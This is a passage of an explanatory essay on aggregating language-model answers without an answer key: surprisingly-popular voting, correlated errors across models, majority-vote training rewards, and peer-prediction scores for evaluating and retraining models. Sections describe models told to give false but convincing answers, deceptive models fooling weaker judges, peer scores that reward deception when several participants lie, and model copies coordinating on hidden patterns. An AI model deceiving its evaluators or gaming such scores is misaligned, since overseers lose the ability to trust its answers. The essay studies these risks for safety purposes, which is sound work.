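The scores don't always require many respondents. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, the gap between the scores for claiming and denying recognition was fairly stable from 10 respondents to about 35. Rare answers require many more, because if 1.7% of people admit to falsifying data, a group of 60 will contain about one such admission. Measuring the effect of the incentive also takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in admissions, the designer needs in each group about 520 people if the rise is from 27% to 35%, and about 1,500 if it is from 0.6% to 1.7%.

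The bonus has to be worth more than people gain by lying. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, a typical honest respondent could have made another $4.17 by claiming to recognize everything, while the $25 bonus was worth $8.33 on average. No realistic bonus will outweigh the risk of losing a career, so anonymity matters more for questions about serious misconduct. The designer can keep the survey anonymous and still reward high scores by basing donations to charity on them. To save respondents' time, the designer can ask a random sample for predictions and use those to score everyone else's answers.

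The control group should have the same average pay, the same prediction questions and a plain request for honesty. Any difference between the groups will then come from the promise or the score. If the survey shows payments as it goes along, a third group could see them without the promise, to help separate the two effects. Where the subject allows, a few invented items are an easy check on all the groups. If claiming to recognize them earns a higher score than denying it, the score is rewarding false answers, and the designer shouldn't tell the next group that honest answers score higher.

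## Polling a panel of language models

A designer can also ask language models these questions. They cost far less than people and can answer the same question hundreds of times. But the surprisingly popular rule only helps if some respondents have information that the others lack, which is doubtful for language models because they are trained on much of the same text.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on five openly available models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, was fairly high. Other prompts asked each model for its confidence and for the percentage of language models it expected to answer yes.

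The researchers used 35 expert-level questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 questions each on facts, common sense and events that happened after the models' training. All had two possible answers. The five rules were majority vote, taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, weighting votes by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer picked at random. These are the results for two of the question sets, with each model polled separately:

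| Model | Expert questions: single answer | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | Factual questions: single answer | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 10.1% | 11.7% | 11.2% | 74.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 8.4% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 25.1% | 22.8% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
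| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |

According to an appendix to the paper, the surprisingly popular rule brings large gains on Humanity's Last Exam and lowers accuracy on the factual questions, but the table shows neither effect. For the pooled panel, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was even right on 80% of the exam questions, according to the main text.

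That 80% is probably a poor guide to how the rule would do on other questions. The exam's creators tried each question on leading models and kept the ones the models got wrong. When there are only two possible answers, this selects questions on which models lean the wrong way, so a rule that contradicts them looks good. There were also only 35 questions, so each one changes the score by almost three percentage points.

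The other question sets have problems too. On future events, single answers were right about half the time, so they may have contained no information for any rule to extract. The common-sense results look like a scoring error. GPT-oss-120B's single answers were right 65% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 41% of the time. For both figures to be correct, the model's answers would have to be almost unanimous whenever the majority was right and split about 60 to 40 whenever the majority was wrong. Splits that close should often reverse when the temperature changes, but only 1.5% of the majority answers on these questions did.

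The experiment is therefore good evidence against large gains from polling models like these. It can't rule out a gain of a few points, since even the results on 100 factual questions have margins of error of eight to ten points.

### Predicting the panel without knowing the answer

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that the models were better at predicting what other models would say than at judging what was true. Their predictions of the vote closely followed the actual vote, but their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. This may be partly because the panel was easy to predict. Changing the temperature reversed a model's most common answer only 2.9% of the time. A model can also learn how often a claim is repeated without learning whether it is correct.

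The surprisingly popular rule works poorly when models accurately predict the panel's answers. It worked for the Philadelphia question because people who wrongly said yes underestimated how many others would say no. If 80% of a panel says yes and every model predicts about 80%, no answer is surprisingly popular, and any small gap between the actual and predicted shares is noise.

Asking the models for predictions in a separate prompt may have made this worse, because no prediction was tied to a particular answer. People predict others' answers after forming their own view, which is why informed and uninformed people predict differently. The 25 answers from one model also all draw on the same knowledge, so five "no" answers among them are not equivalent to answers from five better-informed respondents.

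To find out whether models agree even when no answer is correct, the researchers gave them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for complete agreement. Some pairs of models reached 0.35. For models that use the four letters equally often, this means agreeing 51% of the time instead of the 25% expected by chance.

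Kappa already allows for a general preference for one letter, so the models must have been reacting to the strings in similar ways. For example, they may pick an option letter more often when it appears in the string. That would be a shared signal that takes little effort to observe, like the color of the cameras. The control doesn't show how much such habits matter when models have some information about the question.

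### The inverse rule

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculate the models' predictions from their answers to many questions instead of asking for them. If two models agree 56% of the time, they treat one model's answer as a prediction that the other will give the same answer with a probability of 56%. They shuffle the options first, so that no option is more likely than another in advance.

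Their theorem shows that majority vote gives the right answer a larger average lead over the alternatives than the surprisingly popular rule does. Each vote for an answer raises the predicted number of votes for that answer, so the surprisingly popular rule subtracts the most from the answers with the most support. This helps when a crowd shares a misconception, but the theorem rules that out by assuming that every model does better than chance and that the models' errors are independent. An extension allows some questions to be harder than others, but still assumes that models which get a question wrong don't favor the same wrong option. The theorem doesn't establish whether real panels meet these conditions.

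Ai and colleagues also propose an *inverse surprisingly popular* rule, which subtracts the votes one would have predicted if each model had given a different answer. Suppose each question has three options. Model 1 is right 90% of the time and Models 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The designer doesn't know this, but can see that Model 1 agrees with each of the others 56% of the time, while Models 2 and 3 agree with each other 44% of the time. On a new question, Model 1 says A, Model 2 says B and Model 3 says C.

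Given that Model 1 said A, the chance that Model 2 also says A is 56%, and the surprisingly popular rule counts this toward the predicted votes for A. If Model 1 had said B or C, the chance would have been 22%, and the inverse rule counts that instead. Doing this for every pair of models, and averaging each model's two predictions, gives these totals:

| Answer | Votes | Predicted votes | Lead under the surprisingly popular rule | Predicted votes under the inverse rule | Lead under the inverse rule | Chance that the answer is right |
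|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.06 | −0.06 | 0.97 | +0.03 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 0.97 | +0.03 | 1.015 | −0.015 | 12.5% |
| C | 1 | 0.97 | +0.03 | 1.015 | −0.015 | 12.5% |

The inverse rule picks A, the answer from the model that agrees most with the others. The surprisingly popular rule picks B or C, and majority vote produces a three-way tie.

With only three models, the inverse rule does little more than break ties. If Model 1 says A and Models 2 and 3 say B, it picks B, although A would be right 64% of the time. Ai and colleagues' other method handles this case better. It uses the agreement rates to calculate the models' accuracies, which are 90%, 60% and 60%. With three options, it then gives a model with accuracy *x* a weight of ln(2*x*/(1 − *x*)). Model 1 gets 2.89 and the others get 1.10 each, so the method picks A.

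The researchers tried these rules on GPT-4o and three smaller open models. The tasks were choosing the better of two chatbot responses, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and predicting which women would drop out of a telephone health program for mothers.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response (UltraFeedback) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
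| Exam questions (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Dropping out (ARMMAN) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

These gains are small but require almost nothing beyond the models' answers, which the designer already has. On exam questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, majority vote was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7%, and the estimated weights 24.8%.

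Both methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so they can fail when models share mistakes. In the three-model example, suppose Models 2 and 3 shared most of their mistakes and agreed 90% of the time. With the other agreement rates unchanged, the inverse rule would pick B or C.

The Bayesian truth serum hasn't improved accuracy either. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu (2026) had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of the serum was about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote, as was the surprisingly popular rule. A smaller test with 150 general-knowledge and reasoning questions showed the same pattern.

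The serum did produce more realistic confidence levels. Calibration error measures the gap between a method's confidence and how often it is right, so a method that reports 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time is off by ten points. The versions of the serum lowered this error by 21% to 32% compared with majority vote. Liu attributes the improvement to the serum pulling extreme confidence toward the middle, which slightly hurts accuracy but corrects overconfidence. A designer with some labeled items might get the same benefit by lowering the panel's stated confidence until it matches the panel's accuracy on those items.

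### How much ten votes are worth

If several models tend to fail on the same questions, their votes carry less information than the same number of independent votes. For *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested a panel of ten judges, using five small open models with two different prompts each. Each judge chose the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

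More capable models made more similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. This experiment didn't test the surprisingly popular rule, and the models in Denisov-Blanch's and Ai's studies are older and mostly smaller. But the rule has less information to use if the strongest models tend to make the same mistakes.

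The formula measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how accurate the panel is. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the equivalent number to 3.8, but that panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Even unanimous panels can be wrong fairly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Part of the difference may come from ambiguous sentences, since the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would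 have achieved. Samples of ten human answers were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' answers.

Disagreement among the models is still a useful warning. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% of the time when it wasn't. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper, suggests using the panel's answers to decide which questions need more checking, for example by looking up evidence or asking a person.

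Choosing models from different developers gives limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models. In Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three versions of Google's Gemini. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used readings of models' internal activity to measure how often two models accept the same false claim. Pairing different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models, that rate rose slightly. How often each model errs matters at least as much as how similar the models are.

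Choosing panel members for their measured diversity may work somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that such panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten of its tests, though the difference was often only about one question in a hundred.

The surprisingly popular rule was designed for cases where most people share the same error, as they do about Philadelphia, so shared errors alone don't defeat it. It fails if nobody gives the right answer, or if those who do have merely guessed. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no rule that chooses among the models' answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems.

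Lucky guesses are harder to rule out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure doesn't show that the panel usually contains an informed minority.

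### Why voting works better in mathematics

Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports that a simple vote among four models from different companies gives much better results than taking the most common answer among twelve candidate solutions from a single model. Each of the four models solves the problem once, and the answer that most of them reach determines which of the twelve candidates to accept.

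| Problems | Most common answer from one model | Agreement across four models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 competition problems from 2024 (AIME) | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| 674 olympiad problems | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| 198 graduate science questions (GPQA) | 33.3% | 35.9% |

The first gain is only six problems, and the last could be due to chance, but the olympiad result is solid. Yet these models' errors had an average correlation of 0.47, more than twice the average for Hossain and colleagues' ten judges.

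The correlation shows whether models fail on the same problems. The result of a vote also depends on whether they give the same wrong answer. Suppose two of five models solve a problem and three fail. If the question is yes-or-no, the three that fail must give the same answer, so they win the vote. If the answer is a number, they may give three different numbers, and the two correct models win. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also points out that the right answer can get the most votes even if most votes are wrong.

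Liu measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on the 60 competition problems, but it happened on 0.4% of MATH-500, 3.0% of the science questions and 14.3% of a broad exam with up to ten options per question. Models guessing at random among that many options would rarely agree, so the models must often lean toward the same wrong option. A unanimous panel was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but 70.2% on the exam.

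Models can agree on wrong answers in mathematics too. When several models got the same MATH problem wrong in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' data, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors in rough estimates of unknown quantities had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, even after limiting the influence of extreme cases. Averaging such estimates leaves most of the shared error in place.

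Removing the answer options is not a reliable way to improve a panel. When Chen asked the same 79 science questions with and without options, average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without. No model correctly answered ten of the questions without options, but with options, at least one model got each question right. Removing the options can lead models to give different wrong answers, but it also prevents them from recognizing the right answer in a list or guessing it from one.

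Liu also measures the gains against repeated answers from one model, a weaker test than comparing the panel with its best member. Chen tried all 455 combinations of three models from a pool of 15. On average, the majority vote was ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three models on a hard set of questions, and two points less accurate on an easier mix, because weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Liu agrees that voting doesn't beat the best member when the models are very unequal. Voting is more useful when the designer can't find out which model is best.

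### What to check before using a panel

The designer should start with about 200 labeled items similar to the real ones, which was enough for Kohli's estimates to settle. The designer can use these to measure how accurate each model is, how strongly the models' errors are correlated, and how often models that are wrong give the same wrong answer. If one model beats the panel's majority vote, the designer can use that model instead of the panel.

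If labels aren't available, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Two models that accept both claims must have made the same mistake. But the test misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Before using the surprisingly popular rule, the designer should check the labeled items that the majority gets wrong for an informed minority. Asking again with the options in a different order helps separate knowledge from luck, because a model that knows the answer should keep giving it. Each model should answer first and then predict the answers of this particular panel, so that its prediction can reflect what it knows. The rule helps only if the average prediction overstates the vote for the wrong answer. The designer should also count the right answers that the rule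 would overturn. If the majority is wrong on 30 of 200 items, and the rule corrects 10 of these but overturns 12 of the other 170, majority vote is better.

Finally, the poll should include some questions that have no answer, in the same format as the real ones. These could be random strings or questions about invented people and places. If the models agree on these almost as often as on the real questions, their agreement on the real ones is weak evidence that their answers are correct.

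## Using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models

Polling a panel produces one answer to each question, whereas a developer who wants to compare models or train one needs a score for each model's answer. Without an answer key, developers usually ask another model to judge the answers, but a strong model may be able to fool a weaker judge. Qiu and colleagues instead use peer prediction, with a language model supplying the forecasts that the original method calculates from a known prior.

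### How the score works

Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. A separate model, which the paper calls the *expert*, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. This second participant's score is the logarithm of the later estimate minus the logarithm of the earlier one. The expert may be much weaker than the participants, and it never grades their answers.

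Suppose the question is why ice floats, and Model B answers that water expands as it freezes. Before seeing Model A's answer, the expert gives B's answer a probability of 0.02. If A also wrote that water expands, the expert might raise this to 0.06, and A would score ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10. If A instead made up a convincing story about trapped air, the probability might fall to 0.01, and A would score ln(0.01/0.02) = −0.69. The designer repeats this with the other participants in B's place and averages the results.

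In the experiments, the expert reads a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The researchers then feed in Bob's actual answer and record the probability the expert assigns to it. Most answers are several hundred words long, so the score depends mainly on the reasoning and only slightly on the final answer.

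The researchers pair the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. They train on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the higher-scoring answer and less likely to produce the lower-scoring one.

### What the two theorems assume

If the expert's probabilities are right, the average score is the mutual information between the two participants' answers, so a participant can't raise it by misreporting its beliefs. Under the first theorem, if all participants and experts share a prior over everyone's answers, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. The expert has to know this prior, although the designer doesn't.

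The second theorem allows the priors to differ, as long as they all come from the same population. It also assumes limits on how far two priors can disagree and how strongly one answer can predict another. With enough participants and experts, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than a small amount by answering dishonestly when everyone else is honest.

The theorem requires very large numbers of participants and experts. For a question with four options, if the two limits add up to 2 and the gain must be at most 0.1 with 95% probability, its formula requires about 1,470 of each. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, it requires more than a million of each. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem can't explain its success.

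### Retraining a deceptive model

The researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine, and rewrote them to require free-form answers. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers told one copy to give false but convincing answers. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many.

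They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Retraining it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer score recovered most of the lost accuracy. Retraining it on grades from a model judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

This is an impressive result for such a small expert, but three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so a lie would usually stand out. The researchers compared the peer score with judges, but not with a simple reward for resembling the other answers, which might also have worked. Retraining a Llama that hadn't been taught to deceive changed its accuracy very little, so the method seems to restore honesty without adding knowledge.

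Peer scores also compared models well. With a 7B expert, Llama-3.1-405B tended to score higher than the 70B version, which tended to score higher than the 8B one. Peer scores from small experts distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones even when the participants were more than 100 times the experts' size. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The pattern was similar for a model that was never instructed to deceive but learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

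The results are much weaker when the aim is to find correct answers. This table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answer was right:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency between answers | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
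| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome explains only a small part of why the correlations are low, although Qiu and colleagues give it as the reason. If half the answers were right and the scores followed a bell curve, a score that separated right from wrong answers perfectly would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with the outcome. The comparison also can't explain why the correlation turns negative.

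Averaging over whole domains gives stronger correlations for mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82). But the correlation is only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where the models tended to score higher when they were less accurate.

The score can also reward deception if enough participants deceive. In one test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the result varied by domain when three were.

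### Why a weaker expert might do better

The paper explains the advantage of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone depends on the witness, so honest testimony helps more and lies do more harm. An honest witness and a lying one make about the same difference to a juror who can work it out, because that juror learns little from either.

This may be part of the explanation, but it implies that a strong expert's scores should become uninformative, not that they should favor wrong answers. The expert's size also matters less consistently than the explanation suggests. In another test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. Averaged over six participant models, the honest copy scored higher 74% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B as the expert, 58% with Qwen2.5-3B, 73% with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 62% with Mistral-7B, which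 is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B.

There is another possible explanation, which also accounts for the negative correlations. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of two participants is right 90% of the time. If one is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time, because they share some mistakes. A well-informed expert knows all this, while an uninformed expert starts at 50% for each answer and moves to 70% for whichever answer it is shown.

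| An honest participant's answer | Average score with the well-informed expert | Average score with the uninformed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Wrong | 0.63 | −0.04 |

The well-informed expert already expects the right answer, so it learns little from seeing it. A wrong answer is rare, and the expert learns more from it about what the other participant may have said, so it scores higher. This is consistent with the first theorem, because a participant that believes the wrong answer would score −0.36 on average by giving the right one. Honesty is still each participant's best choice. But a developer who trains a model on the higher-scoring of two answers would train it to give the wrong answer.

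The uninformed expert, by contrast, rewards agreement. Weak experts may therefore do better because they turn the score into something like a majority vote. Qiu and colleagues tried to rule out a similar explanation by using participants from different model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Weaker experts still did better. But correct honest answers resemble one another even across model families, while there are many ways to lie, so these tests don't rule out that explanation.

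The results with only two participants are especially hard to explain with the theory. The score for A's help in predicting B is the logarithm of P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)), which stays the same if A and B trade places. An expert with consistent probabilities would therefore give an honest participant and a deceptive one nearly the same score. If small experts give the honest one a higher score, their probabilities must be inconsistent in a way that helps the honest participant, or some other detail of the procedure must be responsible. The designer can't assume that a new expert will give honest participants the same advantage, and should test several experts on questions with known answers, as the paper recommends.

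### Scores for written reviews

The idea of using a language model to make the forecasts comes from earlier work on human-written reviews. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores a review by how well a model that has read it can predict another reviewer's text. The designer no longer needs a prior for every possible review, because the model has learned from a vast amount of text which statements tend to appear together.

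In their theory, careful and honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's forecasts are close enough to the true probabilities, and a reviewer's possible gain from doing otherwise shrinks as the forecasts improve. This doesn't contradict the advantage of weak experts, because the theory concerns what a reviewer gains by being honest and careful, not which of two honest reviews is correct.

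A reviewer could still earn points by repeating the paper's abstract, since other reviews will mention the same things. A second version of the score gives the predicting model the abstract, so that repeating it adds nothing to the score. Both versions first use a language model to summarize the reviews, to remove similarities in style.

The researchers tested both scores on reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Human reviews scored highest on average, followed by reviews from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. Supplying the abstract increased the penalty for machine-written reviews. This ranking may not hold for current models, which write much better reviews. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) builds on the same scores to compare how informative different models' reviews are.

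In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a simpler test that doesn't require access to a model's probabilities. They show a model two texts and ask whether both respond to the same source, for example whether they summarize the same document. If the model correctly classifies 80% of the real pairs and 70% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of pairs scores zero.

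They then altered the texts to try to fool the evaluation. Their score still ranked a pair of faithful texts above a pair containing a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for model judges. Random ranking would be right 50% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if the writers add material that is shared but unhelpful. For example, if two summarizers both copy the document's first sentence, their texts become easier to match but no more useful.

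### Paying models that check answers

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reward the models that check answers. One model proposes answers, and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, label them correct or incorrect. Each checker earns a reward, Kong's determinant score, computed by comparing its labels with those of the other two. Over ten rounds, an algorithm adjusts each checker's probabilities of saying "correct" to raise its score, without changing the models' parameters. The three checkers then vote on whether each answer is correct.

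| Test | Best of four other methods | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on the middle two tests are large. On GPQA, all the methods did worse than random guessing among the four options.

It is less clear that the gains come from honesty. On ARC-Challenge, the two weaker checkers rose from 57% and 60% to 86%, while the strongest rose only from 83% to 85%. If the checkers' first labels were their honest judgments, a truthful equilibrium would have left them unchanged. The two weaker checkers must have changed more than a quarter of their answers, probably because they learned to agree with the others. None of the other four methods let the checkers influence one another, so we can't tell from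 the comparison whether the determinant score works better than simply rewarding agreement.

### Models with preferences of their own

A model might also care about something other than its score. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI agents with unknown preferences and shows that peer scores can in principle get them to do anything they are able to do. Suppose two agents both want to approve a project, whatever its quality, but the designer wants approval only for good projects. Good and bad projects are equally likely. Both agents see a favorable signal if the project is good, and exactly one does if it is bad.

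An agent with a favorable signal thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent's signal is favorable too, while an agent with an unfavorable signal is certain that the other's is favorable. Because these beliefs differ, the designer can use peer prediction with a quadratic scoring rule, which makes telling the truth worth 2/9 of a point more than lying, whichever signal the agent saw. The designer multiplies the scores by a number large enough to outweigh any benefit from lying, cancels the agent's own gain from approving, and imposes an unlimited penalty for disobeying.

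The argument is a version of Cremer and McLean's auction result, and its assumptions are just as strong. The designer has to know what each type of agent believes about the others, and no two types can have the same beliefs. An agent's type includes its preferences and abilities. Bergemann and colleagues call the result a benchmark. They also assume that an AI developer can increase rewards at no cost, but some training methods ignore the size of a reward. For example, only the ranking of the answers affected training in Qiu's experiment, so multiplying every score by a million would have changed nothing.

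### Majority vote as a reward

A common way to train without an answer key is to have a model answer the same question many times and reward the answers that match the most common one. This is output agreement among copies of one model. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, two of its independent answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A model that starts at 60% can raise this by becoming more certain of the right answer, but one that starts at 40% can raise it by becoming more certain of the wrong answer.

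*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this. On a single question, the reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward one, whether or not that answer is correct. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that a common training method speeds this up by dividing each reward by the standard deviation within its group of answers. If 10 of 16 answers agree, each of the other six gets an adjusted reward of −1.3. If 15 agree, the other answer gets −3.9, even if it is correct.

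Yet majority-vote training often works. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to how each training step combines the changes suggested by hundreds of questions. Correct labels tend to push the model in a common direction, such as toward better reasoning, while wrong labels push it in unrelated directions that largely cancel out. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

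They tested this by corrupting labels and measuring how closely the direction of training matched the direction with correct labels. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The effect depended on whether the errors had something in common. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the value stayed at about 1. Flipping 20% according to the length of the answer lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 30% that way made it negative.

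They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. With majority-vote rewards, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 24 percentage points, almost as much as the 26 points with correct labels. But the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% with correct labels. Most of the benefit came from the model giving its most common answer more often. Still, on 13 of the 66 hardest problems where the most common answer had been wrong, it became right, which couldn't happen if training on each question only reinforced the most common answer to that question.

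*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority-vote rewards improved only models with extra training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B got better at science questions for a while, but collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Llama-3.2-3B improved when it was first trained on worked solutions, and improved more when it was also trained on additional mathematical text. A model apparently needs to reason fairly well before rewarding it for agreeing with itself helps.

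Training on a small set of questions may be riskier, because errors can build up each time the model sees the same questions. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the problems from a single mathematics competition. The model's answers became uniform much faster under majority vote than with correct labels, and the training favored consistent wrong answers. Wilson's explanation also implies that majority vote should fail on widely shared misconceptions, like the one about Philadelphia, where the errors have a common direction.

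Adding other models doesn't necessarily prevent collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of models judged a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the panel accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

### Where training ends up

Unlike majority vote, Qiu's score doesn't reward a constant answer, because the expert can predict it from the example questions in its prompt. But if all the copies already give the constant answer, a single copy that gives a different one also scores about zero, so the score provides no training signal for the model to recover.

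The theorems also compare only different ways of reporting a fixed private answer, while training can change the answer itself. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they can coordinate without communicating. Suppose they learned to choose among four options by some pattern in the wording of the question. An expert that can't detect the pattern would give each option 25% beforehand and nearly 100% to the right prediction afterward. The copies would then score ln 4 (about 1.39), the highest average possible with four options. Lu's remedy of showing the predictor the shared information works only if the predictor can detect the pattern, which a weak expert is less likely to do.

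If a model and its peers are already honest, an equilibrium theorem implies that a small change toward dishonesty shouldn't increase the model's reward, so the reward alone shouldn't push it away from honesty. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model starting elsewhere will become honest, and the yes-or-no example above ends at opposite answers depending on where it starts. Copies of one model also can't depart from honesty one at a time, because every training step changes all of them.

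Chen and colleagues prove that their checkers converge to a truthful equilibrium, but they assume that the checkers start close to truthful behavior and stay close to it. They also assume that the payoffs have a single peak in that region, so the checkers can't get stuck at another one. The proof therefore doesn't cover a model that starts out deceptive.

Qiu's retraining experiment started with a deceptive model, but the researchers generated and ranked all the answers in advance, mostly using honest copies, and the answers didn't change as the model learned. This setup is close to the theorem's assumption that everyone else is honest. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model and its peers kept training on one another's new answers for hundreds of steps, conditions under which majority-vote training has collapsed.

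A developer who trains a model on these scores should therefore keep the peers fixed, or at least not update them along with the model. The peers should include models from other families, although these may share some errors. Training on new questions is safer than repeating a small set, and the developer should hold out a few hundred questions with known answers. Training should stop if the model's answers become more uniform, or if its peer score rises while its accuracy on the held-out questions stops improving.

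## Telling what a model knows from what it predicts people believe

Held-out questions with known answers can show whether training has made a model less accurate, but only on questions people can answer. On harder questions, the model may have learned to give the answer people would believe instead of the one its own information supports. People wouldn't notice this from the answers they can check, because there the two are usually the same.

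*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem of training a model to report what it knows. "Knows" here means that the model contains the information and uses it to make predictions, whether or not it has beliefs as people do.

### The diamond and the camera

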